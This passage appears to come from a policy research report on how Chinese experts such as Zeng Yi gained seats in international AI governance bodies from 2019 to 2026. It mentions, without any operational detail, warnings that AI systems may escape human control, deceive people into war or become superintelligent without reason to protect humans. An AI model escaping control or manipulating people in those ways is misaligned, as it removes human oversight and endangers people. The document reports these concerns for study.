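Foreign officials and scholars could also get to know Zeng Yi outside UNESCO before 2023. When UNESCO's Director-General appointed him in March 2020, he already had a seat at WHO and contacts among Cambridge researchers who study extreme AI risks. If his later hosts knew him through one of these channels, his UNESCO seat explains less of his standing. Other Chinese experts worked on tests for medical AI, and diplomats spoke for China in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

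### WHO's expert group and its guidance

WHO's Director-General appointed an expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health in September 2019. Its members were specialists in ethics, digital technology, law and human rights, and experts from health ministries. According to WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*, they were to identify ethical problems, develop principles and a framework, and advise WHO, governments, companies and health providers. The group began its work with a three-day consultation in early October.

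Zeng received his WHO seat after joining the National Governance Committee and leading the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. Either could have brought him to WHO's attention, but WHO's reasons for choosing him are unknown.

The group's guidance appeared on 28 June 2021, and WHO (2021) presented it as the first global report on AI in health. It contains six principles, which the experts agreed by consensus:

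- protect human autonomy, so that people stay in control of medical decisions
- promote well-being, safety and the public interest
- make systems transparent, explainable and intelligible
- foster responsibility and accountability
- ensure inclusiveness and equity
- promote AI that is sustainable and "responsive", which means that people keep checking how it performs in use

ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), a later edition of the guidance, lists 21 members of the expert group. Zeng is the only one from a Chinese institution. Alex Wang of Tencent presented at one of the group's meetings, and Calvin Ho of the University of Hong Kong was an outside reviewer.

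Zeng's research centre mentions his contribution in its notice *WHO Guidance on Ethics and Governance of AI for Health* (2022), but he probably had less influence over the wording than at UNESCO, where the experts had the final say over their draft. At WHO, two staff members led the work, a consultant was the lead writer, and the group's co-chairs, from Switzerland and India, provided overall guidance. The document's six principles do not include harmony, the idea most associated with Zeng.

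The guidance has a section on the "loss of human control in clinical care", but it concerns machines replacing a doctor's judgement, not frontier risk. A more pointed passage on epidemics warns that using AI to track people's movements, or to identify who should be quarantined, can lead to discrimination and heavily affect human rights. The passage names no country, but the description fits the health-code apps China was using at the time, among other systems. Zeng is still listed as a contributor, which is a small sign that he could take part as an individual, though nobody outside the group knows whether he supported that passage.

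The WHO seat may have mattered more for the contacts it offered Zeng. The group's observers included officials from UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the US Food and Drug Administration. The OECD and the Council of Europe had little or no place for Chinese experts in their own AI work, so Zeng was unlikely to meet their officials elsewhere. He joined UNESCO's group six months after WHO set up its own, and the WHO seat may have helped him get the UNESCO one. But the list of observers does not show when each attended, so he may have met the UNESCO official only after his appointment there.

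The expert group later worked on WHO's guidance on large multi-modal models, general-purpose systems that handle text, images and other kinds of data. BrainCog lists Zeng as a current member.

### Chinese officials and companies in the health focus group

WHO and the ITU also ran a joint Focus Group on AI for Health, which dealt mainly with testing. A hospital considering software that claims to detect tumours needs to know how well it works on patients whose data the developers never used. ITU's *Onboarding document* describes two goals: common guidelines for such evaluations and an online platform where independent testers could compare systems. The idea came out of the AI for Good summit of May 2018, and the group first met that September.

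Anyone could join the group free of charge, so membership alone is no evidence of standing. The management posts are better evidence. Xu Shan of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology was one of six vice-chairs. Her academy, which comes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, hosted the group's fourth meeting in Shanghai in April 2019. Slides from May 2019 by the group's German chair (Wiegand, 2019) list Peng Liang of China as a vice-chair of the working group on regulation, alongside representatives of the American, European and German medicines regulators. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health* records that Wu Jianrong of Tencent led the work on endoscopy.

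China prepared for the focus group early. Xu (2019), in *Considerations on FG-AI4H*, lists a "domestic mobilization meeting" in Beijing in June 2018, a month before WHO and the ITU formally created the group. Her slides also describe a domestic support group that included the medicines regulator, about 30 technology companies and ten leading hospitals. The support group resembles the mirror committee behind China's work in SC 42. Xu also asked how the focus group's documents could become formal standards and how countries could best involve their industries.

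Xu's career is a reasonable example of one seat leading to others. A speaker's biography from PMAC, a health-policy conference in Thailand, describes her as head of a WHO collaborating centre, an institution that WHO designates to support its work. It also lists her as a member of a WHO roster of digital health experts and a WHO working group on vaccination certificates, and as co-chair of the focus group's team on COVID-19. The last two roles arose from the pandemic, so she must have taken them up after becoming vice-chair.

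All these posts were in digital health, however. Xu's standing grew among people who already worked in her field, and nothing in her record suggests that it carried over to frontier risk. Her job at a ministry's research academy could also account for much of her standing.

### Diplomats in the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts particular kinds of arms, such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The talks take place in Geneva in a "Group of Governmental Experts", whose members belong to national delegations, unlike the independent experts at UNESCO and WHO.

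China sent five people to the 2019 meetings, according to the UN's *List of participants* (2019). Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament, led two foreign ministry officials, an expert from the defence ministry and an official from the agency in charge of the defence industry. None came from a university. Some other delegations included academics, such as a Japanese professor of international studies and a professor with the Holy See, so the rules allowed China to bring an academic such as Zeng or Xue Lan.

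Organisers could also invite experts to speak. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists five speakers for a session on military technology in August 2018, from two American military colleges, University College London, the Red Cross and an Indian company. The panel had no Chinese member, though a Chinese delegate spoke in the discussion afterwards.

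The diplomats nevertheless came closer to the idea of losing control of AI than the UNESCO drafters did in their final text. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types and lists five characteristics of the unacceptable type. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started and kills indiscriminately. It also "evolves", learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected.

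The definition is narrow, since a weapon apparently has to have all five characteristics. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not switch off and that attacked indiscriminately, so a ban based on this definition would require China or any other country to give up very little. But the fifth characteristic describes a machine that becomes more capable than its makers intended. Chinese officials were warning about this in a security forum before 2023, with no visible help from the scholars who held UN expert seats.

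### What the two position papers asked for

Li Song submitted a broader paper to the convention's review conference on 13 December 2021. According to Xinhua (2021), he called it China's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI. The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021) asks countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI or use it to start wars or pursue hegemony. It says weapons should comply with international humanitarian law and remain under human control, and people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also says governments should regulate military AI according to its level of risk and avoid using technologies too early if they could have serious consequences. The paper calls for a universal international regime and opposes "drawing ideological lines" in technology,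 an apparent reference to American restrictions.

*Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, interpreted China's paper as an attempt to present the country as a responsible power. There is some support for this interpretation, because China's paper proposes no inspections and does not say which existing weapons would break its rules. Its demand that people always be able to stop a weapon is more specific, and other countries could hold China to it in later talks.

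The second paper followed on 16 November 2022, when Li presented it to another meeting under the same convention (Xinhua (2022)). Its subject was the ethical governance of AI in general, so an arms-control meeting was a strange place for it. The copy in AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), part of a database of AI laws and policies, sets out requests under four headings:

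- On regulation, governments should put ethics first, set up early-warning systems and "bear in mind worst-case scenarios".
- On research and development, they should require developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to improve transparency and data quality.
- On use, they should evaluate products before deployment, protect privacy and prepare emergency measures.
- On international cooperation, they should share the benefits of AI, oppose "exclusive groups" and work towards an international agreement on AI ethics.

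### Did the papers draw on UNESCO's work?

The 2021 paper does not mention UNESCO, although Li submitted it about three weeks after China joined in adopting the Recommendation. In it, China asks countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms" when they develop weapons. The Recommendation's global norms, including the one that reserves life-and-death decisions for humans, were an obvious alternative. CNA, an American research organisation, connected the two texts by covering them in the same issue of *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), where it also noted that observers did not expect China to give up mass surveillance.

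The requests in the 2022 paper do not cite UNESCO either, but some of the language is closer to that of UNESCO's Recommendation. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* quotes a warning that misuse of AI may undermine human dignity and violate "human rights and fundamental freedoms". The paper also pairs fairness with non-discrimination, as the Recommendation does. But these are standard UN expressions, and almost every set of AI principles includes transparency and privacy. "Agile governance", a more distinctive term in the paper, was one of the eight principles that the National Governance Committee issued in 2019. The paper says that China based its points on its own policies and practices, with reference to useful international experience.

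The paper differs from the Recommendation in two ways that matter more than the similarities. It opposes the "illegal" collection of personal information, so its objection does not cover surveillance that a government has authorised by law. It also calls for international agreement on AI ethics, a year after UNESCO's members had adopted a common text on the subject, so Beijing apparently did not think the Recommendation had settled the matter.

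In *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, an article for the international edition of the state newspaper China Daily, Zeng (2022) himself described the paper's values as consistent with UNESCO's Recommendation. He did not claim that the officials had used UNESCO's text or that he had advised them. Most of the documents he discussed as background were Chinese laws and guidelines.

The byline lists Zeng's professorship and his place on the National Governance Committee, but not his UNESCO or WHO seat. He or the newspaper evidently thought his domestic posts were the credentials that mattered when explaining Chinese policy to foreign readers.

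### Zeng's ties to Cambridge

Zeng's contact with researchers on extreme AI risk developed separately. From 2018 to 2021 he sat on the international advisory board of a Cambridge project called "Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks". The project, as its title suggests, studied how the risks of AGI might depend on the way people build it. This post alone does not establish a close relationship, because an advisory board may rarely meet and the evidence for Zeng's membership is his own group's list.

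A paper that Zeng wrote with Cambridge researchers is better evidence. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* appeared in Philosophy & Technology in 2020. Its first author, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, worked at Cambridge's centres for existential risk and the future of intelligence. The other co-authors were Jess Whittlestone and Liu Yang, also at Cambridge, and Liu Zhe, the Peking University philosopher whom Huw Price had invited to the 2018 AI for Good summit in Geneva. That invitation had therefore become part of a longer collaboration.

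The paper focuses on relations between East Asia and the West. Its main claim, as summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), a digest of recent research, is that mistrust and misunderstanding between cultures often obstruct cooperation more than fundamental ethical disagreements do. The five authors use "cooperation" to mean different populations working together so that AI benefits their societies, which does not require everyone to follow the same standards.

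They give two reasons why real disagreements need not prevent cooperation. Countries need common rules in only some areas, and can set their own in others. They can also agree on a practical measure while justifying it differently. For example, a Confucian scholar and a human-rights lawyer might both want a hospital to explain an AI system's decisions, the scholar to preserve trust between doctor and patient and the lawyer to protect the patient's rights.

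The paper's proposals are mostly for universities. It recommends translating important documents, publishing in several languages, exchanging researchers and setting up joint research on questions on which cultures disagree. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) took up the argument within months and also recommended multilingual publication and exchanges.

Whether such measures would help depends on where the mistrust comes from. If Western readers know Chinese thinking on AI only from newspaper reports about social credit, translation could reduce much of their mistrust. But some distrust comes from understanding the other side. The campaigners who objected to Chinese firms' proposals for facial-recognition standards knew what the proposals said and disliked them. Governments with very different practices agreed on UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance but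 left the term undefined, which supports both explanations.

China's 2022 position paper faintly echoes the earlier paper by encouraging "transnational, interdisciplinary, and cross-cultural exchanges". Zeng highlighted this request in his China Daily article, but the phrase is too common to show that he supplied it.

Zeng also became co-director of a China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It is unclear whether he took that post before or after his UNESCO appointment. Neither the centre's name nor the 2020 paper is specifically about extreme risk. Zeng knew people who worked on the subject, but much of their work together was on AI ethics more broadly.

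### Oxford, New York and the American exchanges

After joining UNESCO's group, Zeng became a member of the advisory council of Oxford's institute for ethics in AI and an adviser to the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs in New York, both in 2021, according to BrainCog. Both organisations deal with ethics in general, and the timing of the appointments fits the idea that a UN seat attracts further invitations.

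Zeng's Carnegie Council profile mentions UNESCO and WHO, but its wording is almost identical to that of his Leverhulme Centre profile. He or his staff probably wrote both, so the profile does not show which of his posts impressed the Carnegie Council. It features an online event from April 2021 on "meaningful inclusivity" in governing AI. The organisers of an event on that theme had good reason to want a Chinese expert, whether or not he had worked for the UN.

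Xue Lan and Fu Ying had other connections to American institutions. Xue took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and taught at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996, so he had met American scholars of public policy two decades before the first AI for Good summit. Fu took up AI after a diplomatic career in which she served as vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain. In 2019 her centre at Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In 2020 she and John Allen, a retired American general and then president of Brookings, published a pair of essays in the magazine Noema about how the two countries could reduce the risks of military AI.

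Fu was not a scientist or an AI ethicist, and owed her place in the dialogue to her diplomatic career. Her American counterparts wanted someone who understood the Chinese government and could talk to it. She is an unusually clear example of a participant chosen for her rank at home. Her case also shows that private institutes could reach people close to governments without going through the UN.

### Which contacts came first

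The order of Zeng's posts is as follows.

| Date | Post or publication | Main contacts it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cambridge advisory board on AGI and its risks, until 2021 | Researchers on AI risk |
| 2018 | World Economic Forum council on values, ethics and innovation, until 2019 | Business leaders, scholars and officials |
| March 2019 | National Governance Committee | Chinese officials, scholars and companies |
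| 2019 | World Economic Forum council on China, until 2020 | Business leaders, scholars and officials |
| September 2019 | WHO expert group | Health ethicists and international officials |
| March 2020 | UNESCO expert group | Ethicists and UNESCO officials, later government delegations |
| 2020 | Paper on cross-cultural cooperation | Cambridge scholars |
| 2021 | Advisory posts at Oxford and the Carnegie Council | Scholars of ethics and international affairs |

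UNESCO cannot have introduced Zeng to Cambridge, and work on the joint paper probably also began before his UNESCO appointment, because academic articles usually take many months to write and publish. If a Cambridge researcher recommended him in 2023, that researcher had known of him before he held any UN seat. His foreign contacts may even have made him a more attractive candidate for WHO and UNESCO.

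Defenders of the UN seats can reply that the two kinds of contact reach different people. Scholars can write papers with Zeng and invite him to workshops, but a government organising a summit needs guests whom other governments will accept. An official who had never read his work could see from a UN appointment that he was a safe choice. Zeng also worked with international officials at WHO, and at UNESCO he went on to represent China in the negotiation between governments, which is experience Cambridge could not have given him.

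This reply is partly persuasive, but its distinction is too sharp. Researchers could reach UN agencies too, as Liu Zhe's invitation to Geneva showed. The seats also gave access to only certain parts of government, since WHO deals mainly with health ministries, and UNESCO with officials responsible for education, science and culture. Frontier risk is partly a security question, and on security China had sent diplomats and defence officials.

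Within the Chinese government, the foreign ministry's arms-control department appears to have been in charge of the subject. The ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists the 2022 ethics paper under that department, along with China's main statements on AI governance since 2023. A week after Li Song presented the paper in Geneva, Zeng explained it to readers abroad in China Daily. That article is the best sign before 2023 that he had some connection with this side of policy.

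## 2023, the year of the first frontier-risk meetings

Two weeks after Li Song presented China's paper on AI ethics in Geneva, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within a year, governments were holding meetings on frontier risk. Whom the hosts chose to invite from China, and the credentials they cited, are the most direct evidence so far of whether the earlier UN seats mattered.

### Two open letters

The first big appeal of 2023 was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed. They needed no invitation, and many used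 a form on the institute's website, so a signature is evidence of what someone thought but not of their standing.

The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quoted some of the letter's signatories from mainland China and Hong Kong. They included the founder of a start-up, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, and Zhang Yizhe, whom a copy of the article in Communications Today identifies as an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Zhang disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped that companies would coordinate their work on large models. None of those quoted had been prominent in the UN bodies or standards committees.

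Zeng Yi also signed the letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that works on extreme AI risk. He and three colleagues then reported Chinese opinion on the letter in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), based on an anonymous online questionnaire answered by 566 people. About 27 per cent supported the pause, and a further 6 per cent wanted to pause work on all large models. Some 31 per cent were against a pause, and 30 per cent thought it would not work. Far more, 91 per cent, supported a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in "social services".

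Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not reliably represent Chinese opinion as a whole. The survey is more useful as evidence that Zeng was explaining Chinese views on the letter, unprompted, to English-language readers within weeks of its publication.

The second appeal, published in May, was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask anyone to stop anything, which made it easier for company heads to sign. More than 370 experts and industry figures signed, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The three Chinese researchers were Zeng; Ya-Qin Zhang, who headed Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research; and Xianyuan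 Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The centre's website now also lists Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

Zeng is the only one of these four known to have held a UN expert seat. TechNode did not mention the seat. The only detail it added about him was that he had co-written the 2020 Cambridge paper on cross-cultural cooperation.

Hosts looking for Chinese experts on extreme risk had few to choose from. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a summary of research by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, dates the first worries among leading Chinese experts to 2016 but describes them as exceptions. The subject became common in expert debate only in 2023. Zeng had included superintelligence in the Beijing AI Principles four years earlier, so he would have stood out on this subject even without his work for UNESCO.

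### Zeng at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. The United Kingdom held the Council presidency that month, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by the independent organisation Security Council Report, called the meeting one of the presidency's signature events. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. The briefers were António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Zeng.

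The presiding country normally proposes the subject and the outside speakers. Britain circulated its plans four days before the meeting, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), but does not appear to have explained publicly why it wanted Zeng. The list included someone from an American company, so a speaker from China, the other leading AI power, was an obvious counterpart. The best clue to why Britain chose Zeng in particular is the UK government's press release *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, which identifies him as director of his laboratory and co-director of the China-UK Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

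British officials cited a British connection rather than his work for two UN agencies, though that work would have suited a UN meeting. This suggests that direct contacts brought him the invitation, but it isn't conclusive, because a press office writing for British readers would mention a British link anyway.

According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Cleverly introduced Zeng simply as "Mr. Yi Zeng, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences". He invited both outside speakers under rule 39, which allows the Council to hear people it considers competent on a subject, speaking in a personal capacity. Guterres had already named UNESCO's Recommendation among the existing texts that governments could build on, but neither he nor Cleverly mentioned that Zeng had helped to write it. No member objected to the speakers, so China at least accepted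 Britain's choice, though it is unknown whether Britain had consulted China first.

Zeng told the Council that he was giving his "personal view", and he published the text on his research centre's website as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). Much of it was about present-day systems, which he described as information-processing tools that lack real understanding. He argued that nobody should therefore trust them to make decisions for people. He also said they should not conduct diplomatic negotiations or pretend to be human. He called for "sufficient, effective and responsible" human control of all weapons that use AI, and said the people in charge must not be given more information than they can handle.

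He then said that AI carried a risk of "causing the extinction of humankind" in the short and long term. In the short term, he said, people had found no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans, and he said that finding one might take decades.

The short-term half of the argument is hard to follow because Zeng did not explain how tools without understanding could kill everyone by exploiting human weaknesses. He may have been thinking of AI deceiving people into starting a war. The long-term half is closer to the usual concern among AI-risk researchers, that a system far more capable than people might have no reason to keep them alive. But Zeng suggested a remedy of his own, that people may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. Governments had removed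 the word "harmony" from UNESCO's text two years before, and Zeng was now offering much the same idea as a way for humanity to survive.

Zeng said that humans should always make the final decision on nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. That was a safe position, because Guterres asked for agreement on the same principle at the meeting. Zeng also recalled a boy asking him whether AI could help a nuclear bomb divert an asteroid. Zeng thought the idea risky and scientifically doubtful, but better than countries using AI to attack each other with nuclear weapons. His only institutional proposal was a Security Council working group on AI, which he favored because he expected experts to reach consensus more easily than governments.

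China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke later in the meeting. According to the UN's summary, he called AI a double-edged sword whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it. He wanted countries to put ethics first, and leading companies to avoid developing technology that could have serious negative consequences. He also asked for equal access to AI for developing countries, and described the laws and plans China had adopted since 2017. In the summary, he mentions neither extinction nor nuclear weapons. AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* classifies the speech under more familiar harms, including discrimination, harmful content and violations of privacy.

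The two men agreed that AI needed rules but differed on how bad the worst outcome could be. The difference does not seem to have embarrassed Beijing. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published Zeng's briefing the next day. Zeng could say in a personal capacity what the ambassador had not said for the government. This may have made him more useful both to foreign hosts, who got a Chinese speaker willing to talk about extinction, and to Beijing, which did not have to take a position on it.

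### The UN advisory body

Guterres also told the Security Council that he was setting up a board of experts on AI. He had first proposed it in his 2020 plan for digital cooperation, which followed the report of the panel that Jack Ma co-chaired. The UN secretariat invited people to nominate themselves or others to serve in a personal capacity, and sought a balance of regions, genders, ages and disciplines (*Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*). Other organisations, such as eTrade for all, passed the notice on (*High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*).

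The UN received more than 2,000 nominations. It had planned for up to 32 experts, according to the UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, but Guterres announced 39 members, from 33 countries, on 26 October 2023. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists two from China, Zeng and Zhang Linghan. Only the United States had more, with three. A global body on AI was almost certain to include someone from China, so Zeng and Zhang were competing mostly with other Chinese nominees. The list does not show who nominated them.

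The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* contains official biographies that allow a direct test of whether serving on UNESCO's Ad Hoc Expert Group helped people gain seats on the UN body. Three biographies mention the group: those of Zeng; Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of South Africa, who had chaired it; and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist and member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council. At least one other member, Amandeep Singh Gill, had also belonged to the group, though his biography does not mention it.

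Gill's case is different because he sat on the new body as the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, a post he had held since June 2022. Three of the other 23 UNESCO drafters (13 per cent) became members, whereas fewer than 2 per cent of all nominations succeeded. This large gap does not prove that the UNESCO seat made the difference, because whatever led to the drafters' selection in 2020 could also have led to their selection in 2023. It is also unclear how many drafters put themselves forward.

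The figures suggest that the UN tends to reappoint experts it has already worked with. This habit has little to do with China, since the other drafters came from South Africa, Saudi Arabia and India. It also extends beyond this group. Virginia Dignum, a professor in Sweden, belonged to UNESCO's later group on implementing the Recommendation, and Anna Abramova of Russia had been a consultant to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Such a habit could have helped Zeng, because Gill, the UN's senior official for technology, had spent part of 2020 drafting a text with him and knew how he worked. It is not known whether Gill had any say in Zeng's selection.

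Zhang Linghan joined the same body, though her biography lists no earlier international seat, only a period as a visiting scholar at Cornell University. She had written a book on the regulation of algorithms, helped draft Chinese laws and sat on an expert committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. China had issued some of the world's first rules on algorithms and generative AI, and the UN had good reason to want a lawyer who knew them. The call's stated aim of balancing genders and disciplines may also have helped her, since Zeng was a male scientist. Her position in China and her field therefore seem to explain her selection, and her case shows that even the UN did not require an earlier UN seat.

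The effect of the UNESCO seat also cannot be separated from that of Zeng's other advantages. Several members of the advisory body were interested in extreme risk. Its co-chair, James Manyika of Google, and Mira Murati of OpenAI had signed the extinction statement in May, as Zeng had. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer, had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre where one of Zeng's co-authors worked. The UN evidently did not object to such views and may have wanted them represented.

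The body worked for about a year and published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The body's main lasting result is the independent scientific panel on AI, which is to publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the panel as the direct product of one of the report's recommendations. That recommendation can't be traced to Zeng. The panel fits his statement to the Security Council that experts could agree more easily than governments, but Guterres had referred at the same meeting to the UN's climate science panel as a possible model.

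### Chinese guests at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its decision to invite China was controversial in Britain because relations between the two countries were tense. Less than a week before the summit, LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that ministers expected a Chinese delegation but would wait to see who came.

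The host invited China, and Beijing chose Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, for the official seat. Reuters reported that representatives of the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent would accompany him. Wu's ministry had set up the National Governance Committee, so the part of the government that Xue Lan and Zeng advised was leading for China.

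The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names institutions rather than individuals. It puts the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI under academia and civil society, alongside universities and think tanks from other countries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* confirms that the academy, Alibaba and Tencent took part, and that Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, attended.

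Different governments probably selected different guests. Reuters grouped the academy and the two companies with Wu's delegation, which suggests that Beijing chose them or at least agreed to them. Britain also had a reason to want the companies there. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's British organisers, told UKTN (2023) that the aim was to scrutinise companies "building systems with potentially dangerous capabilities", and both Alibaba and Tencent were developing large models. The British hosts most likely invited Concordia AI directly, since it does not appear in the Reuters report, works on the summit's subject and has close contacts with foreign researchers.

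Zeng works for the academy and may have been one of its representatives. Even if he was, the guest list would not show whether he attended as a former UN drafter, as a laboratory director or as someone the British had already invited to New York.

In his speech Wu asked for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say in governing it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. Two weeks earlier President Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which also called for human control and for discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The government was moving towards the subjects Zeng had raised in July, though it still left out extinction.

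### The scientists' statements

Chinese academics went further than Wu. On 31 October, the day before the summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists released a joint statement they had agreed on that month at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Some of the Chinese signatories were also due at Bletchley. The group warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and thought AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to make developers register their most capable models, and to agree on limits beyond which a system must be shut down. They also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funds on safety and governance.

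*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, names the four people who convened the meeting. It describes the two Chinese conveners, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, as a Turing Award winner and the founding dean of a Tsinghua institute, respectively. Neither is known to have held a seat in the UN's work on AI ethics.

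*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article by 24 experts, made similar proposals at about the same time. Concordia AI highlights four Chinese co-authors: Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. Xue and Gao both belonged to the National Governance Committee. Xue had spoken on a single panel at the first AI for Good summit, and Gao has no known UN seat. Zeng, who also belonged to the committee and had sat in two UN expert groups, was not a co-author. One article with few authors is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that experts needed a UN record for hosts to find them.

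In Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI saw signs that Chinese and foreign scientists agree that the risks are important. But the signatories already took the subject seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think.

### The credentials behind Zeng's invitations

Zeng took part in more of these events than any other Chinese expert who had held a UN seat, and descriptions of him varied. In June he published the article *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), which included a list of his posts.

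| Source in 2023 | Description of Zeng | UN seats cited |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May | Professor and laboratory director | None |
| Zeng's own article, June | Director of a laboratory and two research centres, member of the National Governance Committee, member of UNESCO's group | UNESCO |
| UK government, July | Laboratory director, co-director of the China-UK centre | None |
| Cleverly at the Security Council, July | Institute of Automation | None |
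| UN list of members, October | Professor and laboratory director | None |
| UN biography, advisory body | Research posts, then Chinese committees, then UN groups | UNESCO and WHO |

The two longest descriptions of Zeng mention the seats. He wrote one himself and probably supplied the other. Short introductions rarely include committee work, so most of the omissions mean little. The omission from the British press release means more, because it had room for a second credential and listed the China-UK centre instead. Zeng evidently came to value the UNESCO seat more when he wrote about global risk. His China Daily byline of November 2022 listed only Chinese posts, but six months later he added UNESCO.

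Within the UN, Zeng's earlier seats plausibly helped him join the advisory body, since many former UNESCO drafters became members and the UN's envoy knew their work well. Ma did not become a member, even though his panel had led to the plan for the body. No host outside the UN is known to have cited a UN seat as the reason for an invitation. The British had their own link to Zeng, Yao was a famous scientist, and Wu came because of his official post.

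Recognition abroad may also have raised these experts' position in China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that AI safety became a legitimate policy concern in China because senior Chinese figures attended Bletchley and signed the extinction statement, though it still ranked below economic growth. If so, the experts' domestic rank after 2023 was partly a result of foreign invitations, which makes it harder to treat that rank as a separate explanation for later invitations.

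## Who spoke for China on frontier risk, 2024 to 2026

Standing panels, a regular scientific report and a series of dialogues on frontier risk began after 2023, and all of them needed participants from China. Zeng Yi took part in many of them, alongside scientists and policy scholars who had no record of UN work. When the United States and China began direct talks on AI in 2026, trade officials led the Chinese side.

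### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, at Bletchley Park. China nominated Zeng for the report's first advisory panel, and a British government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), still listed him as a member in July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way. China chose a professor, while several other countries chose officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser and a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. The UN nominated Amandeep Singh Gill, who had helped draft UNESCO's text with Zeng in 2020.

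The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published in February 2026 and lists the countries that nominated panel members, but refers readers to a website for the names. The list includes China but not the United States. Zeng therefore probably still held China's place, though Beijing could have replaced him after July.

The panel gives only technical feedback, and an independent writing team decides the report's content. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on that team and so contributed more directly to the text than China's nominee did. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the 24 senior advisers. None of these three is known to have held an international seat before 2023. The report credits 18 companies as reviewers, none of them Chinese.

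### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

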